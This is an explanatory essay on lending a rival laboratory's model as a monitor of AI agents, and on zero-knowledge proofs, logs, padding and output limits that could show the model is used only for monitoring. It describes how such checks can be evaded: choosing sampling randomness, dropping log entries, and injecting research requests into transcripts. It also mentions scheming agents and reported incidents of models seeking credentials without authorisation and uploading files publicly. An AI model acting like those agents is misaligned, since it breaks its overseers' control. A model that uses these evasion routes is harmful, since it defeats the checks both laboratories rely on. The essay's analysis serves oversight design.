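# Zero-knowledge proofs that a rival's AI model is used only for monitoring

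## Why a laboratory would run a rival's model, and what each side wants to hide

Cross-laboratory monitoring is a proposal for a laboratory to monitor its AI agents with a competitor's model. Agents are language models that carry out long tasks on their own, writing code, running it and acting on the results. A laboratory with thousands of agents cannot have people read everything they do, so it passes their records to a second model, a monitor, which flags dangerous actions. The laboratory that lends the monitor is the *owner*, and the one that runs it on its own agents' records is the *borrower*. The owner wants proof that the borrower uses the model only for monitoring. The borrower may be willing to give that proof if it does not have to show a rival what its agents are doing.

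A laboratory might use a competitor's model as a monitor because a monitor should not share the faults of the agents it monitors. In the forum essay *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, Cleo argues that if a laboratory deploys only copies of its most trusted model, either all the copies are scheming (secretly working against their developers) or none are. If they are scheming, using one copy to monitor another is of little use. Cleo expects the failures of models from different companies to be less correlated.

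The evidence for that expectation is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard's data, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This was more likely when the models shared a provider or an architecture, which favours borrowing from outside. But the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different providers, and a frontier laboratory would be borrowing that kind of model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for chance overlap. In the proposal's favour, it finds that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so a laboratory's own model is likely to grade its own agents leniently. Both papers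 measure wrong answers and skewed scores, which are different from an agent deliberately hiding what it is doing. A rival's model is probably a more independent monitor than an in-house copy, though it is unclear by how much.

### A proposal of a few sentences

Cleo's essay includes cross-laboratory monitoring in a list. Each laboratory uses its own AI for the main work and asks other laboratories to monitor the safety-critical part, under new security arrangements such as provably secure third-party servers. One reader replied that the lent models should be instructed not to help the borrowing laboratory with AI research, synthetic training data or anything else besides monitoring. The same reader pointed out that laboratories' models differ in ability, so a borrower well ahead of its competitors might do better with its own model.

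In a later comment, Cleo said the main difficulty was that the borrower would have to send its competitor a "zero-knowledge proof" that it was using the model only to watch for catastrophic actions and not to automate research. It would have to do this without leaking what its agents were doing. Cleo put the phrase in quotation marks and may well have meant it loosely. A possible set-up follows in three steps: laboratory A sends its critical code to a third party's server; laboratory B sends its monitor's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to the same server, with an instruction to assist only with monitoring; A then asks the monitor to flag catastrophic actions.

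Cleo does not say what counts as monitoring, who would run the server, what the proof would establish or what it would cost. These are suggestions in a forum thread, and nobody there presents them as a worked-out design. The instruction is not enough by itself, because a borrower that writes the inputs can try to get the model to ignore it, and a borrower that holds the weights can delete it.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, relays a report that the two companies were negotiating access to each other's commercial models for stress tests. Neither would keep the other's data, and the talks had not produced a final agreement. Such testing exposes much less than monitoring would, since a laboratory that monitors its agents with a rival's model has to feed that model a daily record of their work.

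### What each side stands to lose

The owner fears three kinds of misuse. The borrower might use the model for AI research, so the owner would be helping a competitor build its next system faster. The borrower might also use the model to write training data. Or it might copy the model, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on its answers.

Owners have more reason to fear that a rival will use their model for research, because models have become much better at it. *AI is now building its own successor*, from Scripps News, reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from effectively zero in February. "Leads" means that Claude takes a task from a high-level prompt to a finished result while a human mainly reviews and approves. Claude had some part in 90% of the work, and about 30,000 agents were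 doing research and engineering inside the company at any given time. Anthropic reported all these figures itself, using its own definition. Even if the true share is much lower, say a tenth, the model could do as much for a rival that borrowed it, so its owner would be careless to lend it on trust.

The growth in agents also raises the demand for monitors. Anthropic used between 6% and 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task. In its own report that week, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, including seeking credentials without authorisation and uploading files to the public internet.

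The borrower fears that its rival will learn what the monitor reads. A transcript of an agent at work contains code, experimental results and abandoned attempts, so a few weeks of transcripts would show a competitor which ideas the laboratory is pursuing and which it has given up. The agents that most need monitoring are likely to be the ones doing the most valuable research. Harack (2026) describes this worry more generally in *AI Verification*, where companies withhold information because competitors might learn the insights that give them their advantage.

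Which side is exposed depends largely on where the model runs. If the owner runs it on its own servers, as laboratories do when they sell access over the internet, the owner can see every request, including the borrower's transcripts. If the borrower runs it, the borrower can keep its transcripts private, but the owner's weights are on a competitor's servers.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this kind of situation the mutual privacy problem. It involves a model's owner, M, and an outside evaluator, E. Each party *i* knows a set of things, I*ᵢ*, and may need to keep a subset of it, P*ᵢ*, private. For monitoring, the owner's private set holds the weights, and the borrower's holds the code and the transcripts. A good check would tell the owner whether the borrower had kept to the agreed use and reveal nothing else from either private set.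 The paper's survey found that existing methods for outside evaluation rarely account for the evaluator's privacy, so most protect only one party.

The owner may also want to hide exactly how it checks for forbidden research use. Harack notes that a party that knows the detailed content of a test can prepare for it, and so pass while defeating its purpose. But the borrower has good reason to inspect any program that will read its transcripts.

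### What contracts do now

At present the owner's main protection is a contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, including by training competing models, without express approval. OpenAI prohibits its business customers, with some exceptions, from using output to develop competing models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit developers from using the service to build competing models and from trying to extract its weights. A borrower whose agents are developing its next model would probably need a special agreement to use a rival's model, even just to monitor those agents.

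Anthropic's terms include promises that address both sides' fears. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use, and Anthropic may suspend them if it reasonably believes they are breaking the restrictions. Anthropic may not train models on what customers send or receive, and must treat that material as confidential. An owner that suspects misuse can ask for an explanation, but the borrower's most convincing answer is to open the transcripts it wanted to keep private. Damages are also a weak deterrent, because for a breach between the two parties, the terms exclude lost profits and cap liability at the previous twelve months' fees. That is far less than a faster route to a frontier model is worth. A party can still ask a court to order the other to stop.

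*Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic cut off its competitor OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, after learning that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5 before release. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety-sensitive prompts. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety work. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The two companies therefore agreed on what counted as a legitimate purpose but disagreed about whether OpenAI's use fit it, and they had no agreed test to settle the matter.

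A year later OpenAI went further, announcing in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool, because it could not be confident that the new parent company would keep to its terms. It cited earlier breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies but no misuse by Cursor itself. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, OpenAI dropped the plan after the two sides signed a new agreement with stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and after OpenAI improved its own safeguards. OpenAI was still relying largely on a contract, and a proof of restricted use would give an owner in that position stronger assurance.

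### A borrower with a million transcripts a day

The example from here on is an imaginary borrower that sends the lent model 1 million agent transcripts a day, each about 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and gets back a verdict on each. That makes 10 billion tokens of input a day, or nearly 12 transcripts every second. This volume is an assumption, but a plausible one, since it comes to about 33 transcripts per agent per day if the borrower has 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic gives for itself. The *usage log* is the record of every input to and output from the lent model. The owner wants to know something about this log, but the borrower does not want the owner to read it.

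Cryptography makes it possible to commit to the contents of such a log without revealing them. The basic tool is a *hash*, a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used hash SHA-256 turns the text "abc" into 64 characters beginning ba7816bf, and "abcd" into 64 characters beginning 88d4266f. The two strings have no visible relation to each other. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

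A *commitment* uses a hash to fix data now and reveal it later, if at all. Suppose that on Monday the lent model returns the verdict "clear" on a transcript, and the borrower wants to commit to that verdict without disclosing it. The borrower adds a long random number to the word "clear", hashes the two together and sends the owner the result. Without the random number, the owner could hash "clear" and "flag" and see which one matched. When the owner asks to see the verdict on Friday, the borrower hands over the word and the random number, and the owner hashes them and compares the result with Monday's string. The owner could learn nothing useful from the string before Friday, and the borrower could not have switched the verdict to "flag", because it would have needed another random number that produced the same hash.

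*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* builds on this arrangement. The party under scrutiny keeps the full records and gives the other side only signed hashes. The other side can later demand that a random subset of the records be checked in a secure environment. A commitment stops the borrower from changing its records later, but it doesn't stop the borrower from committing to false records on the first day.

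A *Merkle tree* replaces a million separate commitments a day with one. The borrower hashes each log entry together with its random number, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. A million entries take 20 rounds. The 32-byte root commits the borrower to all 10 billion of the day's tokens. If the owner later asks about one entry, the borrower reveals it along with the 20 neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, which total 640 bytes. The owner can then recompute the path without seeing the other 999,999 entries.

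So far the owner can learn about an entry only by reading it. It can use hardware or mathematics to learn something about entries that stay closed. The hardware approach uses an *enclave*, a part of a processor that hides its data even from the machine's operator. An enclave can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which code it is running, and a remote party can check the signature against the chip maker's keys. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* applies this idea to a related problem. A monitor and the party it monitors both sign a plan, and an open-source model inside an attested enclave evaluates only the queries that the plan covers. Both sides must then trust the chip, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current enclaves to withstand a determined attack by a state such as the United States or China.

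The mathematical route is the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to him, and the prover claims that their colours differ. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks whether he did. If the colours differ, the prover is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After enough correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is which colour. The proof protects him through *soundness*, the property that he will accept a false statement only with negligible probability.

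For the borrower, the hidden colours are the transcripts, and the claim is about a computation, such as that a model with certain committed weights, given a certain committed input, produced a certain committed output. Such proofs exist for language models, although *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that producing one has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model. The two laboratories must also agree beforehand on a statement precise enough for a computer to check, and "we used your model only for monitoring" is far too vague.

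## What the proof would state and what it would still reveal

To prove a claim in zero knowledge, the two laboratories first have to write it as a *relation*, a yes-or-no test that a computer can run on two collections of data. The first is the *statement* x, which both sides know. The second is the *witness* w, the evidence for the statement, which only the prover knows. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) sets out proofs about hidden models in this form and calls the test R.

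For a lent monitor, the statement would hold three public values:

x = (c(θ), c(L), Q)

Here c(θ) and c(L) are commitments to the model's weights θ and the usage log L. Q is the *permitted-use rule*, a program that takes a logged input and output and returns 1 if the use was allowed and 0 otherwise. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a model by writing it out as one long string and building a Merkle tree over it. One would commit to a log in much the same way.

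The witness contains all the private data: the weights θ, the random numbers used in the commitments, and N log entries, each with an input aᵢ, an output bᵢ and sampling randomness sᵢ. The witness must include sᵢ because a language model computes probabilities for the next token and then draws one at random, so the same transcript can get different verdicts on two runs. Given sᵢ, the output is a fixed function M(θ, aᵢ, sᵢ), which anyone with the data can recompute.

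"The borrower used the model only for monitoring" then splits into four parts:

1. **Right model:** the weights θ match the commitment c(θ).
2. **Right outputs:** the entries match c(L), and bᵢ = M(θ, aᵢ, sᵢ) for every entry.
3. **Permitted use:** Q(aᵢ, bᵢ) = 1 for every entry.
4. **Log coverage:** every run of the lent model appears among the entries.

The first three parts concern only x and w, so together they can form the relation R, but the fourth concerns what happened in a data centre.

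### A log with three entries

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that a proof system can handle a computation once software rewrites it as additions and multiplications in a finite field, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed prime. Real systems use a very large prime, but 11 is enough for an example.

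Suppose the lent model has a single weight, θ = 3, and computes b = 3a + s. An output of 0 means "clear", 1 means "flag", and any other number means some other kind of answer, such as advice on an experiment. The rule permits only these two verdicts, so every run must satisfy b(b − 1) = 0. A usable rule would have to examine much more than the form of the answer. The borrower made three runs.

| Entry | Input a | Randomness s | Output b | 3a + s | b(b − 1) |
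|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 11, remainder 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 12, remainder 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 18, remainder 7 | 42, remainder 9 |

The model gives all three outputs, but the third breaks the rule, so the borrower cannot prove the claim for this log. The borrower might cheat by writing 0 as the third output, which satisfies the rule. The second part of the claim would then fail, because 3 × 5 + 3 = 18, which leaves 7 when divided by 11. The borrower might also change the weight to 6, since 6 × 5 + 3 = 33 leaves 0, but the commitment fixes the weight at 3.

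A third trick does work. The borrower logs the randomness as 7 instead of 3, and 3 × 5 + 7 = 22 leaves 0. All three parts now hold, although the borrower never received that verdict. The trick is weaker with a real model, because the randomness can only select among answers the model might have given. The remedy is to prevent the borrower from choosing the randomness. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint on proving individual answers from commercial models, derives the randomness by mixing a secret key, which the provider has committed to in advance, with fresh random numbers for each request.

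The simplest trick is to delete entry 3, commit to the other two entries, and prove the claim about those. Every equation still holds, so the proof is valid.

Real models also complicate the second part, because their arithmetic involves rounding that varies with the chip and with how the server groups requests. Requiring exact equality would reject logs from honest providers. Song's relation instead allows a set fraction of the computation to fall outside the expected rounding error and a set fraction of tokens to break the sampling rule. Both limits are one half by default, so a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose these limits to catch sellers who save money by running a cheaper model, which pushes most of the computation outside the expected error. They are very loose for a log whose important content may be a one-word verdict.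 Tightening both limits to a tenth multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

For the third part, a proof can be valid and still certify less than the verifier wanted. Luck and colleagues studied proofs that a hidden model is accurate or fair on an auditor's test data. Even with the cryptography working as intended, a provider that knew the test data in advance could design its training data so that the resulting model scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on fresh examples from the same source. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly open to this kind of attack. A borrower that knows Q can likewise shape a research request until it passes.

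### Why coverage lies outside the proof

Neither x nor w contains any trace of a run that the borrower left out. Song makes the same point about his own statement, which covers possession of a valid record of the computation but not which processor did what. A borrower could use the lent model for research all day, run it overnight on a million harmless transcripts, and prove the first three parts for those. The overnight run would take some computing time, but the proof would contain no false statement.

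*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for secret surveillance orders in the United States that has the same limit. Judges, law enforcement agencies and technology companies post commitments to a shared ledger, and the agencies and companies add proofs that their actions match a court order. The paper says that technology alone cannot make a log correspond to real events. The system relies partly on each party seeing what the other does. If an agency commits to one request and sends the company a different one, the company can report it. If the two collude and post nothing, the ledger does not show it, and the system depends on judges asking for the paperwork when the data is presented as evidence in court. When the borrower runs the model in its own data centre, there is no second party to notice the run.

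*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, by Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, gets better coverage by putting the verifier in the path of the traffic. A gateway on a local network lets encrypted traffic through only if the user attaches a proof that the hidden contents obey the network's policy. Because the traffic has to pass through the gateway, a user cannot evade the check just by leaving some of it unlogged. Users can still wrap forbidden traffic inside permitted traffic, for example with a virtual private network, and the design deliberately does not try to prevent this. An owner would need a similar checkpoint in the path of every run of its model, so its evidence that the proofs cover every run has to come from hardware, network records or inspection.

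### What the definitions guarantee

Three properties define a zero-knowledge proof. P is the prover, V is the verifier, and ⟨P(w), V⟩(x) is V's decision after they exchange messages, where 1 means "accept".

*Completeness* means that an honest prover succeeds. For every pair (x, w) that passes R,

Pr[⟨P(w), V⟩(x) = 1] = 1.

Practical systems often allow a tiny chance of failure here.

*Soundness* means that a cheat fails. If no witness exists for x, then for any cheating prover P*,

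Pr[⟨P*, V⟩(x) = 1] ≤ negl(λ).

The security parameter λ is roughly the length of the keys and hashes, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of λ. *PoCoFL* (2026), a framework for proving that participants in shared training obey a policy, defines soundness for single-message proofs in terms of the probability that a cheating prover produces both a false statement and a proof of it that passes. Song's target is a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, over the whole life of a service, even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) notes that a proof whose soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power is strictly called an *argument*, though people commonly call both kinds proofs.

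Ordinary soundness is too weak for a claim about hashes. So many possible logs hash to any given commitment that, for almost any value of c(L), some log full of permitted uses matches it, even though nobody could find that log. The statement "a good log exists under this commitment" is then true even when the borrower's actual log is full of research. Balan and colleagues give a parallel example. There are more 257-bit inputs than SHA-256 outputs, so at least two of those inputs must share an output, and anyone can prove that such a pair exists without knowing one.

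The owner therefore needs *knowledge soundness*, which requires the borrower to actually have the good log. The definition introduces an *extractor* E, a procedure that examines the cheating prover at work and tries to produce a witness from it:

Pr[V accepts, and (x, E's output) fails R] ≤ negl(λ).

If a prover can regularly convince V, an algorithm called the extractor can recover a valid witness from the prover, so the prover must have had one. The extractor is only part of the mathematical argument, and nobody runs it on the borrower.

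*Zero knowledge* protects the borrower, and its definition also works through an imaginary procedure, the *simulator*. For every efficient verifier V*, there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every pair (x, w) that passes R,

View(V*, x, w) ≈ S(x).

The left side is everything V* sees during the proof, and the right side is what S produces from the statement alone. The sign ≈ means that no feasible test can tell the two apart. The owner could therefore run S itself, without the borrower, and calculate anything it could have calculated after seeing the proof.

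The colour-blind verifier's game shows how this is possible. He could fake a transcript of 20 rounds by tossing a coin for each round and writing down the right answer himself. The fake would look exactly like a transcript of the real game, so he cannot learn from the real transcript which ball is which colour. The fake would not convince anyone else, because he knew each coin toss before he wrote the answer. The prover's answers in the real game are evidence because she did not know the tosses when she answered. In single-message proofs, the simulator needs a comparable advantage, usually control over the public setup or over the answers of an idealised hash function.

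These definitions assume one prover who holds the entire witness, whereas here the owner has the weights and the borrower has the transcripts.

### What a rival can still read

The simulator receives x, so the definition doesn't protect anything in x. It also covers only the proof's messages, and an owner can still see whether and when a proof arrived and how large it was. Song deals with this by defining a *leakage function*, an explicit list of the facts that the simulator receives in addition to the proof's statement, all of which count as disclosed. The list includes the token counts that commercial services already report to customers. It omits any running count of requests, because a customer who saw the count rise between two of its own requests could work out how busy the other customers were.

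A lent monitor would leak several things if the two laboratories took no precautions. The number of proofs, or the size of a single proof covering all the entries, would reveal how many entries there were. Transcript lengths would leak too, because longer transcripts need larger proofs. Commitments posted as each transcript comes in would show when the agents were working. Grubbs and colleagues warn that their proofs still leak whatever the timing and metadata of the underlying traffic reveal. The rule is also public, so if it lists topics that count as research, the borrower learns what its rival looks for, and if it makes exceptions for particular projects, the owner learns that they exist. Grubbs and colleagues have a variant that can sometimes keep the policy secret from the party proving compliance, with moderate extra overhead.

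A competitor could learn a good deal from transcript counts, even without seeing the transcripts. The borrower with 30,000 agents produces 1 million transcripts a day. If the weekend count stays at 980,000, the agents evidently carry on with few people around, and if it falls to 700,000, much of the work still depends on staff starting and directing it. Comparing weekday and weekend counts would thus give the owner a rough idea of how far a rival has automated its research, which it would very much like to know. At 33 transcripts per agent per day, a rise to 1.6 million over three weeks would suggest another 18,000 agents, perhaps for a large push before a release. A sudden fall to almost nothing suggests an outage or a safety pause. If the count holds steady while the average length doubles, the agents are probably working on longer tasks.

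All of these readings could be wrong, because the borrower might only have changed how it splits transcripts or which agents it monitors. The counts also don't reveal which ideas the agents are pursuing, the leak the borrower worries about most. But a rival could combine the counts with other evidence, such as hiring and chip purchases. Per-token billing would reveal the monthly total anyway, so a borrower that wants to hide its volume should negotiate a flat fee before spending anything on cryptography.

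### Padding and fixed schedules

*Padding* makes every entry and every day look the same size. Suppose the longest transcript is 40,000 tokens and the busiest day has 1.6 million transcripts. The borrower pads each transcript to 40,000 tokens and adds blank entries to bring each day's total to 1.6 million. The relation changes slightly to require that each entry either be blank or pass the usual checks. The proof then covers 64 billion tokens a day instead of 10 billion, which multiplies the proving work by 6.4.

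Proving a blank entry takes as much computation as proving a real one. Grubbs and colleagues explain that the circuits for these proofs have no real loops or branches, so the designer has to write out every loop to its worst-case length, and a choice between two cases takes as much computation as both. Blank entries don't require running the model if the owner sees only the proof, but they do if someone is also watching the machines.

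Padding to a few standard sizes takes less computation. With sizes of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, any transcript longer than 5,000 tokens grows to less than twice its length, and the owner learns only how many transcripts fall into each size. Song keeps the proof the same size by always checking the same number of sampled steps, but this leaves the rest unchecked. Under any of these schemes, when a day exceeds the maximum, the borrower must either hold transcripts back, which delays the monitoring of its agents, or reveal that the day was unusually busy.

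Publishing commitments at a fixed rate hides when the model is used. The borrower could publish one 32-byte commitment every minute, even if nothing had happened. That makes 1,440 commitments a day, or only about 46 kilobytes. An average minute covers 694 transcripts, but the commitment is the same length for none or for 10,000. Each commitment should include the previous one, so that the borrower can add to the log but not rewrite it. The proofs also need a fixed schedule and a fixed size, or they will reveal the timing and volume of use.

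The fixed-rate scheme can still reveal idle periods, a small flaw that Song found in his own design. A tree made up only of standard blank entries always has the same root, so anyone who had seen the root from one idle period could recognise the next. Mixing a fresh random number into each published root prevents this.

Frankle and colleagues had a similar concern about surveillance orders, because in a district with few orders, just seeing a commitment from a particular judge could warn a criminal organisation. Their system also lets an agency prove that its request matches some order in a large set, such as all orders from the past month, without revealing which one. A borrower that has to account for one incident could use the same method to show that the transcript belongs to that month's log without revealing which minute it comes from.

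### Noisy totals

An owner may still want a total, perhaps to compare with the capacity of the machines that run its model. *Differential privacy* is a way to publish a total with enough random noise that no protected item makes much difference to the result. Let A be the procedure that adds the noise, and let D and D′ be two versions of the log that differ only by the protected item. A is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

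Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, an observer who starts out thinking it equally likely that the item is in the log can end up at most 73% sure.

For a count, the standard method publishes N + Z, where the noise Z follows the Laplace distribution, with density

(ε / 2Δ) × exp(−ε|z| / Δ).

Δ is the most the protected item can change the count. The standard deviation of the noise, which is its typical size, is √2 × Δ / ε.

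The choice of protected item matters more than the formula. The usual choice is a single entry, so Δ = 1, and at ε = 1 the noise is about 1.4 entries in a daily total of about a million. That protects one transcript very well but does not hide a surge in research. A borrower trying to hide whether a 1,000-agent project was running would need to protect about 33,000 entries a day. The noise would then be about 47,000 entries, a little under 5% of the daily total.

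Daily publication weakens this protection. Averaged over 30 days, the noise falls to about 8,500, so a month-long project that adds 33,000 entries a day would stand out. In the formal accounting, 30 releases at ε = 1 add up to ε = 30, which guarantees practically nothing. Publishing a single monthly total works better. Hiding the project's 990,000 entries then requires noise of about 1.4 million, but that is still a little under 5% of the 30 million total.

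The same noise makes it harder for the owner to check that the log is complete. If the daily total is uncertain by 47,000, a borrower could leave tens of thousands of research queries out of the log, and the difference would look like noise. The borrower could also benefit from choosing the noise. The proof can prevent that if the noise is generated by combining a secret number the borrower committed to beforehand with a number the owner supplies later.

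The owner often does not need a total. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme for proving that a laboratory trained a model on permitted data. The scheme reveals only hashes, budgets, the fact that the training met the policy and, optionally, coarse counters. A borrower could similarly prove that its log held between 500,000 and 2 million entries, from which a rival could learn very little about any particular week.

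### When no proof arrives

The owner has to learn whether the proof succeeded, so a failure unavoidably reveals some information. If the borrower supplies one proof per transcript, the owner learns which transcript failed. One proof for the whole day reveals only a single yes or no, but then one bad entry in a million makes the whole day's proof fail.

Honest failures make this worse. Song calculates that if honest answers fail the rounding test at a rate of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, someone who sends a million suitable requests can learn something about the hidden computation from which ones fail. The example borrower would see about one such failure a day. The owner does not write the transcripts, but it supplied the weights and might in principle have prepared them so that certain content was more likely to fail. Reporting the failure as a technical outage would reveal the same information.

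Song calculates tolerances wide enough that honest runs never fail, provided the chips and their software stay within stated error limits. He reports no false rejections in about 3.8 million individual checks across five models, but the true rate could still be about one in 1.3 million. Because his default proof samples 315 steps per response, a million transcripts a day could produce about 250 failures without contradicting the test. Song also reports that his measurements supported the assumed error limits in one configuration and contradicted them in another. The two laboratories would therefore need to agree in advance on what happens when a proof is missing, since the owner could not tell a rounding error from a forbidden use without looking at the transcript.

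## Telling monitoring from research work

So far, the permitted-use rule Q has been any program that returns 1 for an allowed exchange and 0 for a forbidden one. The two laboratories still have to write that program, which may be the hardest part of the scheme. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which deals with treaties between states, describes secretly running an approved model for a forbidden use as the most challenging violation to defend against. According to the paper, checking that a model is on an approved list is unambiguous, but deciding whether the model's outputs are evidence of forbidden use is a judgement call.

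### What the rule has to exclude

According to a report by the think tank IFP, models of automated AI research usually assume the ability to do software engineering, which means writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which means deciding which experiments are worth trying. A lent monitor could supply both. It does software engineering when it finds a bug in an experiment, and it shows research taste when it says in one word which of two experiments looks more promising.

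The 26% figure quoted earlier comes from the R&D Automation Index, Anthropic's attempt to measure how much of this work its own model does, which it presents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the work Claude "leads" is at AL4. At AL3, one level below, the AI does large chunks of work under close human direction. None of the work had reached AL5 by August 2026.

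IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made the ratings. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

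This method would be hard to turn into a permitted-use rule. Anthropic's raters could draw on messages and documents from around the company, whereas Q has only a single input and output. The index also rates tasks without dividing the credit between models. If the borrower's own agent runs an experiment and the lent model only picks the best of 20 drafts, the task might be at AL4 with or without the lent model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other metrics, such as the capital share of spending on AI research, but these describe a whole company, and no program could calculate them from one exchange.

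Even people with access to a laboratory's internal data find it hard to say how much AI contributes to research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

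Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a reply quoted by ETV Bharat that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap. A model's owner would face the same problem in writing a precise definition of forbidden research help, because its most specific items would be the techniques the owner least wants a rival to know about.

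### Restricting the prompt and the output

The laboratories can avoid some of these judgements by restricting the form of each exchange. The simplest restriction fixes the *prompt*, the instructions that come before each transcript, and the *scaffold*, the software that feeds transcripts to the model and reads its answers. If p is the agreed prompt and t is a transcript, every input must have the form

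a = p followed by t.

A program can check exactly whether each input starts with p. The borrower can then no longer send an open request such as "write a faster training loop".

Even with a fixed prompt, the borrower can put a request for research work inside the transcript. The borrower controls the whole transcript, which might be 10,000 tokens long when the prompt is only 500. Hiding an instruction in material that a model is supposed to review, so that the model obeys it, is called *prompt injection*. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists resistance to it among the requirements for AI inspectors. A fixed prompt also inconveniences an honest borrower, which needs the owner's consent to improve the wording.

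Limiting the output makes an injected request much less useful. The laboratories might allow only a single bit (0 for "clear", 1 for "flag"), a score from 0 to 100, or a written explanation. For the borrower with 1 million transcripts a day, the total daily output differs enormously between these options.

| Output for each transcript | Daily total |
|---|---|
| One bit | 125 kilobytes |
| Score from 0 to 100 | About 830 kilobytes |
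| Explanation of 500 tokens | 500 million tokens, or about 2 gigabytes of text |

The explanations contain about 16,000 times as much data as the one-bit verdicts, and could include working code, experimental designs or training examples. A borrower limited to one-bit outputs could try to extract a 500-token answer one bit at a time, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token would take up to 17 exchanges and the whole answer up to 8,500. At that rate, the whole day's allowance would yield fewer than 120 such answers. A borrower that exploited the predictability of ordinary text would get more, but still could not use the model as a full-time programmer. One-bit outputs therefore practically rule out the use that owners probably fear most, which is using the lent model to complete research tasks.

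Limiting a model to short outputs does not prevent a laboratory from using the model's research taste. The question "Is plan A better than plan B?" has a one-bit answer, and a laboratory that could ask a frontier model a million such questions a day would benefit.

The owner can tighten the limit by capping the number of flags, since a genuine monitor should return "clear" almost every time. Business Today reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. At two per 1,000, the example borrower would see 2,000 flags a day. If the proof also shows that the log contains no more than 2,000 flags, the day's verdicts can carry at most about 2.6 kilobytes of information, down from 125. But the borrower might exceed the cap on a day when many of its agents misbehave at once, and it could not stop monitoring then. The laboratories would have to agree on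 how the borrower could exceed the cap and what it would have to explain afterwards.

All these limits assume that the borrower receives only the final output. A borrower that runs the model on its own machines can also read every intermediate value, including the probability the model computes for each possible next token before it produces the verdict. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't prevent this, because it hides those values only from the verifier, and the borrower is the prover. The output limit therefore works only if a neutral host or secure hardware runs the model and withholds everything else.

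### Signed transcripts and a cap on volume

A rule about the source of the inputs would stop the borrower from making up transcripts. The platform that runs the borrower's agents would add a *digital signature* to each transcript as it records it, and Q would reject any transcript without a valid one. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature for a given text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The proof can also show that no transcript appears twice, which stops the borrower from resubmitting one until it gets an answer it likes.

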